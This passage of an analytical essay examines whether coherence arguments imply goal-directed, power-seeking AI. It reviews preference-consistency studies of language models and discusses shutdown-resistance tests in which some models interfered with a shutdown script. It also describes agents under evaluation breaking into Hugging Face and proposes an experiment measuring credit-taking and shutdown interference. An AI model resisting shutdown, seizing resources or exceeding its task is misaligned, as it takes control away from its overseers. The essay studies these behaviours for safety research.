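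Short plans are also less of a safeguard if the agent chooses the next one itself. An agent whose plan ends on Friday has no reason within that plan to protect anything beyond Friday, but on Saturday it needs some way to choose a new plan. If it tosses a coin or follows an instruction from its operator, each week's plan may be independent of the others. If it chooses based on a fixed preference about how the world will be in thirty years, it could use this week's plan to gather what it will need for next week's, or adopt a thirty-year plan.

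## Whether training and competition produce preferences about outcomes

An agent with a fixed preference about what the world is like in thirty years has reason to gather resources now, whether it acts on that preference directly or through a series of shorter plans. Coherence theorems can't show that a capable machine will have such a preference, but the risk argument may not need them to. It would be worrying enough if the processes that shape machines usually left them caring about distant outcomes.

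### From proof to probability

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) accepts that Shah's construction gives a utility function for any behavior, but argues that coherence can still help us predict which behavior to expect. A loaded die can land on any number, but knowing how it is loaded helps predict the result. Similarly, pressure toward coherence could make some kinds of behavior much more common without ruling any out.

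She also thinks that being able to describe a system as coherent doesn't show that it is coherent. Suppose a shopping assistant signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it first had for $5. We can invent a utility function that ranks these purchases above all others. But perhaps the mechanisms inside the assistant favor a membership, a better membership and more money for the owner, and the balance between them shifts with each decision. Then the assistant has an internal conflict, and its behavior will change if it can notice the conflict and change itself.

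Grace compares this to two parked cars. In one, a couple sits happily talking. In the second, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Both cars are still, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

Pressure toward coherence could come from the agent, which may have reason to revise its preferences. It could also come from the agent's makers, who may have reason to design or select a more consistent agent, or from competition, if consistent agents do better. Grace works out only the first case and expects the others to be similar.

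Revision would not help the risk argument if it were equally likely to lead an agent to any behavior, however pointless. Grace guesses that a revised agent will behave much as before but waste less. An agent that will trade a red ball for anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones, for example, will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire. She also describes two people who keep swapping the driver's seat because they want to go to different places. If one drives north for an hour at 60 miles an hour and the other then drives east for an hour at the same speed, they end up about 85 miles from home, while either alone would have covered 120. So she thinks revision usually makes agents more goal-directed.

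The ball example shows that this depends on how the agent stops the waste. If it buys a red ball for fifteen blue ones and sells it for ten, it loses five. It can prevent this by repair, which means fixing its price at twelve, or by commitment, which means keeping its loose prices but refusing to sell any red ball for less than it paid. Suppose the market price swings between ten and fifteen. The agent with the fixed price buys at ten, sells at fifteen and gains five blue balls each time. The agent with the rule never loses by reselling, but it gains only by chance. Repair therefore makes the agent more effective, while commitment may only protect it from the trader.

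A more effective assistant also isn't always more dangerous. If an assistant respects other people's property on most days, and revision changes it only slightly, it may end up respecting their property every day.

### Whether an incoherent agent has reason to change

Grace herself isn't sure that an incoherent agent's own standards give it a reason to reform. We call the fruit agent's loss of three cents a mistake because the agent prefers more money to less. But it also preferred the result of every trade that led to the loss. It could just as well conclude that losing three cents is good, because the loss amounts to three improvements in a row.

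The problem can spread to everything the agent values. Suppose it is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will swap an apple for $2, the $2 for two apples, and the two apples for $4. It will also make these swaps in reverse, going from $4 back to one apple. If it also considers a loaf of bread worth $2, then the loaf is worth one apple and also two apples. Such an agent can equally count becoming more coherent or less coherent as an improvement. People do seem to grow more consistent over time, so something must push them that way, but the money-pump argument doesn't show what it is.

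One possible answer is that the agent compares whole policies instead of single trades. The fruit agent directly prefers an apple and three cents to an apple alone, so it has a reason to stop trading in a circle. But it can stop without changing its preferences about fruit, so an agent that reforms itself for this reason might commit to refusing some trades instead of repairing its preferences.

Grace also wrote a summary of the debate, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which lists what must be true before an agent corrects its own inconsistent preferences. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may involve all its preferences at once. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to be worth its attention. The prospect of loss must move it toward coherence rather than away from it. And it must be able to change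 its own preferences. The summary concludes that pressure toward coherence exists but may often be too weak to matter.

Humans, for instance, still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. In her essay, Grace warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans that long to learn, and because inconsistency may have had advantages. Hypocrisy, for example, can benefit social animals.

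Under the copy of the essay that Grace posted on LessWrong as KatjaGrace, a commenter suggested that a creature that keeps meeting the same money pump might just install a trick that blocks it, which would reduce the pressure to become coherent. The shopping assistant, for example, could make a small commitment by adopting a rule against paying more for a membership that offers less. The rule would save its owner a dollar a week but leave its internal conflict unchanged.

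Grace's doubt doesn't apply to pressure from the agent's makers, because their own preferences determine what counts as an improvement. An owner might refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and the owner's AI might then buy one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be coherent, since it can consistently value red balls more on Tuesdays, and if so it has no reason to change. The owner does have a reason to change it, because the two of them together could have done better. But this pressure isn't quite toward coherence, since it can remove a coherent preference that the owner dislikes, and it leaves in place any inconsistency that never leaves the owner worse off.

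### Starting with some goals

Shah replied that Grace had misunderstood which claim he was disputing. He thinks her argument works if we assume that an agent cares about things and that these things are probably simple. But he thinks this assumes goal-directedness, and he had denied only that intelligence alone gives a system goals. He questioned whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cares about anything, and he could imagine a superintelligent expert system (a program that reasons from stored rules and facts) that doesn't. Another commenter suggested replacing "imply" in his title with "entail", because people also use "imply" for what is merely likely. The essay's title now uses "entail".

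Grace then distinguished weak goals from strong ones. A system with weak goals has some drive toward something at least sometimes, while a system with strong goals pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Pressure toward coherence could turn weak goals into strong ones. Shah agreed that this argument was sensible, though neither claimed to know how strong the pressure is. Both thought it probably doesn't act on a system with no goals at all. Shah still considered the step from intelligence to weak goals poorly supported.

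Even weak goals may be a large assumption. Ngo objected that Grace never satisfactorily explains what preferences inside a system are. In a footnote, Grace suggests that something inside a system might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favor certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. But having such preferences is nearly what it means to be goal-directed. A system that has them already has the first of the chess robot's five properties, and becoming coherent would only help it act on them.

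When Shah wrote *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, he doubted that deep reinforcement learning (training neural networks by rewarding what they do) would be enough to produce general AI. He later said he had come to think this more likely, and so thought powerful systems were more likely to be goal-directed, though it was still unclear to him whether this kind of training produces goal-directed systems.

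### The argument from simplicity

The commenter who had told Shah that no real machine could store a separate entry for every possible history wanted to go further and conclude that general intelligence requires goal-directed behavior. He compared an incoherent agent to one that understands mathematics except that it thinks 2 + 2 = 5. Such an agent would presumably be hard to build because so much else in mathematics depends on that sum. Shah answered that an AI's beliefs will probably be consistent wherever ours are, but that having consistent beliefs is quite different from having a goal.

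The size of the table does matter for a machine that has to do something well. A tic-tac-toe board has at most 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements, so a program can play perfectly from a table. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so it has about 10^172 arrangements. A program that plays Go well has to work out its moves from something much more compact than a table.

But Shah's twitching robot is even more compact, since it needs about one line of code. If we predicted how machines behave only from the assumption that short rules are more likely, we would predict twitching. To predict planning instead, we have to add that the machine succeeds at a wide range of hard tasks, and the argument then depends mostly on that success. It also leaves open how far the machine's preferences extend. A Go program needs a compact way of choosing good moves, but it doesn't need preferences about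 anything beyond the board.

### The 2026 exchange

In a 2026 comment under Shah's essay, Yudkowsky argues that almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes will penalize strategies that go in circles. He says natural selection does the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they had ranked their desires. A system could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but he expects training to eliminate that preference. He cites an incident in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks agents with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to do this. He also thinks Shah's objection had lost track of the original argument.

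A commenter replied that the argument has two parts. The first has to explain why outcomes matter to the agent, and the second is the claim that if they do, a highly competent agent will pursue resources and power. Shah's point is that the second part isn't enough, because an agent might want to reject all planning and act at random. The commenter agreed that training can make outcomes matter to an agent, especially training on tasks whose results a program can check, which AI companies already use. He strongly expected powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But nobody has proved that it must, and he thought this gave people trying to make AI safe an important opportunity. He also suspected that Yudkowsky had assumed the first part in his earlier writing without arguing for it.

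Yudkowsky's example supports this division. An agent that prefers histories with circular trades, and gets them, is coherent. Training would still remove that preference because it earns poor grades. So the part of his argument that answers Shah relies on what the graders reward, not on coherence.

Training also removes only the waste that affects the grade. Suppose an agent has to write a program, and the grader checks only whether the program passes its tests. An agent that opens and closes the same file forty times can still get full marks. If the grader deducts a hundredth of a point per step, the agent loses 0.8 points for those eighty useless steps, and training will probably eliminate them. Training environments often limit time or penalize its use, so Yudkowsky's prediction seems reasonable for the kinds of waste that recur in them. It is weaker for preferences that never affect the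 agent's behavior during training.

Another commenter objected that "coherence arguments" is the best available name for a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's argument from training, and that many of these entail goal-directed behavior. The first commenter answered that people have consistently used the term for claims about how effective agents behave, not for forecasts about how developers will train them. Either usage is acceptable, but under both, the forecast about training needs evidence about training, which theorems about preferences can't provide.

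### The classroom market

The same commenter gave the example of a play stock market for high school students who don't care about finishing with a lot of play money. They want the ticker to show numbers they find funny, such as 67. The students would pass up plenty of easy profits, so anyone who predicted an efficient market would be wrong.

The reply was that these students would quickly run out of money. Suppose each share pays $50 at the end of the day, and a student with $670 buys as many as he can at $67 to keep the ticker at that price. He buys ten from a classmate who wants money, and ends the day with $500. The next day he can afford seven shares, and the day after, five. After ten days he has $58 and can't buy any. His classmate has gained the other $612, and prices now depend on people like her.

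This result depends on the rules of the game. If the teacher hands out $670 every morning, the ticker can show 67 all year. If the whole class joins in the joke, the money only circulates among them, although students who sell more than they buy will have more influence over prices. A student who plans ahead could avoid bad trades for most of the term and save his money to spend on the joke in one afternoon. Until then, he would handle money as carefully as a classmate who wants it for its own sake. So competition can favor students who don't waste money, but it doesn't make them want money for its own sake or determine what they will do with it.

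A market as a whole becomes more coherent because money moves from some participants to others, and none of them has to change their preferences. A single powerful system has no such participants, and if it also has no rivals, nobody takes over the resources it wastes. It could keep wasting them for a very long time if it started with enough. The commenter who came up with the classroom example accepted that markets create pressure toward coherence, but pointed out that the dispute is about whether a powerful AI would care almost exclusively about outcomes.

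In another LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that a mind contains a sort of market, in which impulses with long-term aims gradually gain control over the rest, and expected any highly capable mind to make itself coherent. Another replied that training data and the environment shape a mind more than its current impulses do, and that an environment might not reward long-term aims at all. The classroom example therefore gives some support to predictions about which systems will have influence after long competition, but much less to predictions about a system that gains power early, before competition has weeded out its peculiarities.

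### Caring about outcomes and scoring well

Training that grades outcomes should produce systems that are good at bringing those outcomes about. It doesn't follow that the systems will care about those outcomes, or about anything that happens after the task ends. Turner's warning about mistaking the training reward for the trained system's goal applies here too.

Suppose developers train an agent on a million office jobs, none longer than a day, and grade the result of each job. At least four kinds of agent could earn the same grades. One wants jobs like these to go well, now and in the future. Another wants only to finish the job it has been given. A third wants as many high grades as it can get. A fourth has learned a large collection of habits that work on such jobs and doesn't represent any goal.

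If somebody plans to switch the agent off at midnight, the first and third have a reason to resist, because they would miss future jobs or future grades. The second has no reason to resist once its job is done. The fourth will do whatever its habits produce in a situation it has never met. We can't tell these agents apart by their grades, because no job continues past midnight. Longer jobs would give better evidence, because an agent that works on something for months has to keep directing its actions toward a result months away. But it might still not care what happens after the job ends.

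Participants in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether training for ability also produces coherence. One doubted it, because people who want to be more capable earn money, befriend powerful people and take courses, while people who want to be more coherent go on long walks and think about what they really want, and time spent on one isn't available for the other. The doubter added that training leaves both people and language models with a tangle of habits that they can't easily inspect. The main reply was that a system must act coherently to complete a long and complicated task, even if its mind needn't be coherent, because the task will fail unless nearly all the actions serve it. The doubter mostly accepted this. If it is right, each run of a system on such a task would be coherent, but the system as a whole might not be.

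A system like that would resemble the committed agent more than the repaired one. It would adopt each job as a plan and follow it until the job was done, perhaps without settled preferences between jobs.

Selection can even produce resource-seeking without any preference for it. A commenter under Shah's essay imagined a chess program that searches through possible continuations, with a neural network controlling which ones it examines. If the program searches very widely early in the game, the computer may run out of memory, and the operating system may shut down other programs. This frees memory for the chess program, which can search further and win more games, so training reinforces searching widely early on, even though the chess program has no representation of the other programs.

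Another commenter replied that the whole story depends on details of how the computer manages memory. A programmer who thought of these details could limit the program's memory without needing a theorem about utility maximizers. This seems right, and it shows how the habit differs from a goal. A program that wanted to win by whatever means work would have a reason to stop the first engineer who tried to install the limit. With only the habit, it would let the engineer proceed unless resisting engineers had also helped it win games in training.

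### What unexploitability adds once we assume selection

If training does produce machines that care about distant outcomes, the risk argument has the premise it was missing, and it is unclear why it should still begin with exploitation. We can test whether it needs to by considering unexploitability and concern for distant outcomes separately.

A machine that refuses every trade and has no preferences can't be exploited, and it is harmless. Another machine runs a chain of factories with great skill in pursuit of a thirty-year goal, but its preferences among fruits are circular, so a trader who knows this can take a few cents from it every day. Although exploitable, this second machine may be very dangerous, because it cares about a distant outcome and is skilled at pursuing it. Fixing its preferences among fruits would make almost no difference to that danger.

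Exploitability would matter more if it affected something the machine needed for its goal. If people could repeatedly get the machine to trade away its computing power, they might be able to keep it under control. But a machine that has survived long competition for computing power has probably lost most weaknesses of this kind. So even after we assume selection, coherence arguments give us some reason to expect that a machine pursuing an outcome won't waste much of what it needs, and that a clever series of offers can't be relied on to stop it. They don't give us a reason to think that the machine pursues an outcome at all.

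Training could protect a machine from exploitation by making its preferences consistent or by making it keep to its plans. Grades depend on what a machine does, so a machine with a consistent ranking and one that keeps to its plans despite circular preferences earn the same grades wherever they act alike. If training repeats the same few traps, a separate rule for each is enough. Once those rules work, inconsistent preferences no longer lower the grade, and training has nothing left to correct. If the traps keep changing, the machine needs a more general solution, which might be a consistent ranking, a policy like Thornley's, or a habit of making a plan for each new situation and sticking to it.

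Developers would see the difference only when a machine faced a choice its plans didn't cover, and they might learn very little from a committed machine's training scores about what it would do then.

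## What tests of current AI systems show

If the risk argument is right, coherence, resistance to exploitation and the pursuit of resources should rise together as machines become more capable. Researchers have looked for each of these in language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current AI agents, but mostly in separate studies. Nearly every study uses a different definition of "coherent".

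### Consistent choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models, none newer than 2024. They drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and made the model pick one. They usually repeated each prompt ten times, and they swapped the order of the options. Then they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and looked for the values that best fit

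P(x chosen over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If two outcomes have averages one unit apart and variances of 0.5 each, for example, the model should pick the better one 84% of the time.

As models became more capable, the fit improved and circular preferences became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Larger models also assigned gambles utilities that were closer to the expected utility of their outcomes.

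The utilities behind these rankings hardly changed when Mazeika and colleagues repeated the questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long, unrelated programming tasks. However, the researchers report most of these checks only for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and its smaller version.

The order of the options matters when a choice is close. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. When the amount was $10,000, it picked the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000, it picked the car in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking the first option as indifference, and they average over both orders. Averaging makes their utility functions fit better, which supports the interpretation.

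But averaging also hides a weakness that a trader could exploit. Suppose GPT-4o still picks whichever option is listed first when the money drops from $3,000 to $2,999. A trader who always lists his own offer first could swap its $3,000 for a car, then the car for $2,999. If the habit holds across a range of prices, it looks more like one of Thornley's preferential gaps than indifference, and a utility function fitted to the averages will not capture it.

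Asking about kayaks also doesn't show whether a model would choose the same way if it had to live with the result. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models from ten providers do the tasks they chose. The models chose between shorter and longer versions of a chore, between questions to answer, and between pieces of office work. Cycles were again rarer in more capable models. Several models had large position biases, which Wang and colleagues removed statistically. The models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, and preferred short versions of tedious tasks. These preferences are about what to do next, and a model could hold all of them consistently without having any preference about how the world turns out.

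Other tests have found less consistency. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, includes a test of models as judges and reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models make consistent choices about money but still react to economically irrelevant features of how the options are laid out.

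Models' choices look least orderly on the topics closest to the risk argument. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson (2025) offered eight models trade-offs involving their own shutdown, deletion, computing hardware and oversight. Of 48 combinations of model and topic, only 5 showed what Mikaelson counts as meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. The second figure is hard to interpret, because a model that accepts shutdown whatever the alternative would show no trade-off even though its choices are perfectly coherent.

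### One noisy ranking or several rankings

A model that picks A over B seven times out of ten could still be consistent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes two ways a rational chooser could vary like this. The chooser might have one ranking and make occasional errors, or have several rankings and use a different one each time.

Several consistent rankings can combine into a cycle, as with Bales's voting board. Suppose a model uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. It then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

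*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that something like this happens in practice, and criticizes Mazeika and colleagues for assuming a single ranking with noise. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, a single ranking with the same kind of noise in every comparison predicts that it will pick A over C at least 80% of the time. In nearly every combination of model and dataset, models broke this rule more often and by larger margins than such noise would explain.

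The criticism is fair, but it doesn't entirely rule out a single ranking. Mazeika and colleagues let noise differ between outcomes, which can also break the 80% rule. If the value the model assigns to A varies a lot, the model may pick A over C only 75% of the time, even though A is on average the best of the three.

Whether a trader can exploit a model depends partly on when the model switches rankings. If it keeps one ranking throughout a conversation, nobody can money-pump it within that conversation, but a trader who returns the next day may find a different ranking. Similarly, if the committed fruit agent tosses a coin to choose each day's plan, nobody can money-pump it within a day, but it may follow a different plan the next day.

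### Betting against a model's answers

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured exploitability directly, but in forecasts rather than preferences. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes someone lose money whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return the next day would fall in various ranges, then computed how much a bettor was guaranteed to win at those odds.

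In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to one range of outcomes for a stock, 0.3833 to the range next to it, and 0.8167 to the two combined. The last number should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. A bettor who backs each separate range and bets against the combined one, staking a third of a unit each time, wins about 0.011 units whatever the stock does.

Averaged over 100 cases, the guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. More accurate models tended to be more coherent, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But adding irrelevant details to the question could raise the profit tenfold. A model may therefore be nearly impossible to exploit in one conversation but easy to exploit in another, and a trader would presumably look for conversations where it is easy to exploit.

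Nobody traded with the models, and each question went to a new session with no memory of the others. The test is therefore a good test of repair, but it is unfair to committed agents, which rely on memory and would fail it even if they never lost money in a real series of trades.

A similar problem affects models that estimate prices on someone's behalf. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items and found that no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the answers. Suppose a shopping assistant values a mug at $12 and a pen at $8, but would pay $6 to swap a pen for a mug. A trader can charge it $6 to swap its pen for a mug, buy the mug back for $12, and sell it another pen for $8. The assistant then has a pen again but is $2 poorer.

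Training can reduce weaknesses like these. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports that models trained against an opponent that searches for profitable bets were no longer exploitable on material they hadn't seen in training. When the researchers left out the part of the training that kept probabilities calibrated, the models settled into what the paper calls a vacuous equilibrium, which resembles the agent that refuses every trade. Both versions of the training made the models' answers more consistent, but neither result suggests that it gave them a goal.

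None of these studies puts a model through a money pump. That would be the most direct test of whether the model can be exploited, and the only kind in which a committed agent could show that it can avoid exploitation.

### Carrying out a task

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how much of its own ability a model uses when someone gives it a goal. The formal measure of goal-directedness by MacDermott and colleagues gives a low score to an agent that tries hard and fails. Everitt and colleagues wanted to separate effort from ability, so they used

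goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. Suppose two random blocks would make a 15 cm tower on average, and the model would build an 18 cm tower if it measured as carefully as it could. If it builds a 17 cm tower, it scores 2/3. Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model's abilities allow by testing it separately on parts of the task, such as measuring a single block.

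Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks, with 30 runs for each number of blocks. On two tasks, both of which required measuring, no model appeared to be fully goal-directed, although the best two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were too close to full goal-directedness to be sure. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap.

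The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so the score seems to measure something about the models themselves. But it covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model trained to keep its answers short might lose points because it was pursuing brevity. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before acting, because they kept making up the environment's replies. The results are therefore little evidence about the agents that companies have released since.

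A model might also pursue its task well until something distracts it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds that an agent coped with tasks that required intermediate goals and with changes to its environment that left the task equally difficult. However, it was sensitive to irrelevant things that looked like goals. Its successes are some evidence of the flexibility that Shah's notion of goal-directedness requires, but only within a small set of artificial environments.

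### Systematic and random errors

A system that fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether failures look more like the pursuit of a wrong goal or more like accidents. They gave the same problem to the same model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Their measure of incoherence is

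error-incoherence = total variance / total error, where error = bias² + variance.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that was random. The pattern also appeared when they compared attempts at the same problem, even though the longer and shorter ones were about equally successful. So it probably isn't only due to harder problems taking longer.

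Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less random on easy questions and equally or more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the random share of the errors, as expected, but an agent can't use averaging to undo an irreversible action, such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes somewhat beyond their data, partly because they measure variance as a share of total error. Suppose a model's squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and its variance from 0.10 to 0.05. Variance's share of the error rises from a quarter to half, even though variance itself has halved.

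An agent can also pursue one goal by different routes. If it wanted spare computing power and chose at random among ways to get it, it might fail different programming tests on each attempt. Those failures would count as variance even if the agent carried out every plan perfectly. Hägele and colleagues say that their tasks didn't have badly specified training objectives, and that bias from such objectives could come to dominate as models improve. So their result is evidence that long tasks are hard to do consistently, and weaker evidence about what a more reliable system would pursue.

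### Shutdown tests

Schlatter and colleagues ran the best-known test of self-preservation for Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how a model worked through a series of questions and learned partway through that asking for the next one would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later questions.

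Some models resisted shutdown in tests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts this as evidence that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that the results for twelve of the models might well count against the idea that resistance is widespread. It also distinguishes this finding from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist shutdown even when resisting would lead to catastrophe.

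Resistance to shutdown in this experiment depended heavily on the instructions. The AI researcher Neel Nanda and a colleague read a model's written reasoning and found that the model was mostly trying to finish the problems it had been given. The reasoning sometimes included speculation that getting around the shutdown script was the real task. When the researchers told the model that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, resistance fell to zero, and it stayed there even when they said they would delete the model and replace it with a better one.

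Palisade replied that confusion can't be the whole explanation. In their tests, some models interfered with the script even after explicit instructions about what had priority. Moving those instructions from the user's message to the developer's, which models are supposed to give more weight, increased the interference. Harder math problems made almost no difference.

Nanda's explanation still involves instrumental reasoning. A model that avoids shutdown so that it can finish its problems reasons much as Omohundro's chess robot does. But it seems to care about avoiding shutdown only until the last problem is done, like the agent that wants only to finish its current job, and a sentence from the operator can override that concern. Nobody in this dispute measured whether the models that resisted shutdown had more consistent preferences than those that complied.

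The same caution applies to the break-in at Hugging Face that Yudkowsky cites. METR, which evaluates AI systems and investigated the incident, judged in August 2026 that the agents were mainly trying to understand how their test was scored. They went far beyond their task to do it, but a motive tied to one test isn't evidence that they wanted resources for anything after it.

### Whether these things rise together

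The table shows how each measure changes as models become more capable.

| Study | What it measures | Change in more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Cycles in stated choices | Fewer |
| Wang and colleagues | Cycles in choices of tasks to do | Fewer |
| Andrews and Sarkar | Guaranteed profit from betting against forecasts | Lower in more accurate models |
| Everitt and colleagues | Share of its own ability a model uses | No strong relation |
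| Hägele and colleagues | Random share of errors | Lower on easy questions, level or higher on hard ones |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Liking for outcomes that give an AI power | No trend without force, lower with force |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Acceptance of changes to its own preferences | Lower |

Only Mazeika and colleagues measured both coherence and something like power-seeking in the same models. They scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, then checked whether models preferred higher-scoring outcomes. Models moderately favored power that didn't involve force, but more capable models didn't favor it more strongly. Most of the more capable models disfavored power gained by force. Preference for power therefore didn't rise with coherence, but reluctance to have preferences changed did, which is closer to what Omohundro predicted.

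All of this evidence comes from answers to hypothetical questions, and the risk argument predicts that systems will seek power as a means to other ends, not that they will like it. Mazeika and colleagues did find signs that models value situations as means to ends. In 20 small scenarios, larger models' ratings of a situation depended more on what it was likely to lead to. But they didn't test whether a model would act to get into a situation it valued in this way.

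One result from Mazeika and colleagues points away from coherence. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and larger sums up to five years later. The answers of more capable models fit a constant discount rate worse and a hyperbolic curve, like the impatient agent's, better. An agent with such a curve changes its mind only if it applies the curve afresh as time passes, which they didn't test. If models do this, then greater capability has brought a weakness that committing to a plan would handle well.

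Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, come closest to testing whether a coherent ranking guides behavior. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method on seven models, and the fitted rankings predicted 94% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving 1,000 people from a terminal illness. Each model wrote pieces in pairs, one for an outcome it ranked high and one for an outcome it ranked low. A panel of three other models judged the writing without seeing what was at stake.

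The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Neither a larger difference in utility nor, on the essay task, letting the models reason first improved the result. Pieces written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time, so the models could write better.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they didn't ignore its promise altogether. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, their writing got worse, winning only 40.5% of the time against pieces with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman mention a related study by Slama and colleagues, in which a model's preferences predicted its donation advice and its refusals but had mixed or no effects on its task performance. Zhou and Ackerman's own study didn't test the most advanced models, and better writing is only one way to pursue an outcome. Still, their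 result is a direct example of consistent choices without the "because" that goal-directedness requires.

### An experiment comparing repair and commitment

None of the researchers in these studies made a model harder to exploit and then checked whether it sought more resources. To test this, researchers could train copies of one language model to have circular preferences among three kinds of voucher and to prefer more money to less, then divide the copies into three groups.

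- Repaired copies get further training on single choices until they rank the vouchers consistently.
- Committed copies get a notebook. They learn to write down a plan before trading and to stick to it, but their single choices stay circular.
- Comparison copies get the same amount of training on something unrelated, such as arithmetic, and remain exploitable.

The researchers would offer every copy a new series of trades and record its losses. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests a suitable measure for a related test, in which a model divides a budget among goods at changing prices. Suppose the model buys an apple for $2 when a banana costs $1, and the next day buys a banana for $2 when an apple costs $1. A trader who bought the cheaper fruit each day could have supplied the same apple and banana and kept $2 of the $4 the model spent.

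Two checks would show whether the training worked as intended. The first is to take away the copies' notebooks, after which the committed copies should start losing money again and the repaired copies should not. The second is to see whether the committed copies still choose in circles when they have no plan. If they don't, the training has accidentally repaired them.

Every copy would then do a job unrelated to vouchers, in a simulation with no access to real systems. Half of each group would try to maximize the number of working parts in a warehouse after 60 days. The other half would process orders for 60 days exactly as a handbook says. Each copy would be able to take another team's computing credits, and an operator would try to switch it off on day 30. The researchers would count the credits each copy took and any attempts it made to prevent the shutdown.

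| What leads to resource-seeking | Which copies should take more credits |
|---|---|
| Avoiding exploitation by any method | Repaired and committed copies, in both jobs |
| Having consistent preferences | Repaired copies, in both jobs |
| Having an outcome to bring about | All copies with the warehouse job, even exploitable ones |

The causes could also combine. For example, repaired copies might take the most credits, but only in the warehouse job. An operator could try to edit the voucher preferences of some copies and the notebooks of others, to see which of the two a copy protects.

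Given the dispute over Palisade's test, the researchers should run every test with and without a clear instruction that shutdown has priority over the job. They should also include a version where the credits are useless. A copy that still takes the credits has probably learned a habit of holding on to things, perhaps from the trading.

Each group would need several separately trained copies of the model. If 10% of runs in one group and 20% in another interfered with the shutdown, 200 runs per group would make the difference about 2.8 standard errors, but only if the runs were independent. Runs of a single copy share any quirks from its training, so 200 of them would mainly be evidence about that copy. Such quirks are a real possibility, since *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* reports that training settings that worked for a small model made a training run with a larger one collapse.

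Vouchers are also an easy case, because losing them doesn't affect the job. In a harder version, the circular preferences would be among kinds of computing credit that the warehouse job needs. Exploitable copies would keep trading away credit they need for the job, and repair or commitment could make them considerably better at getting what they are after.
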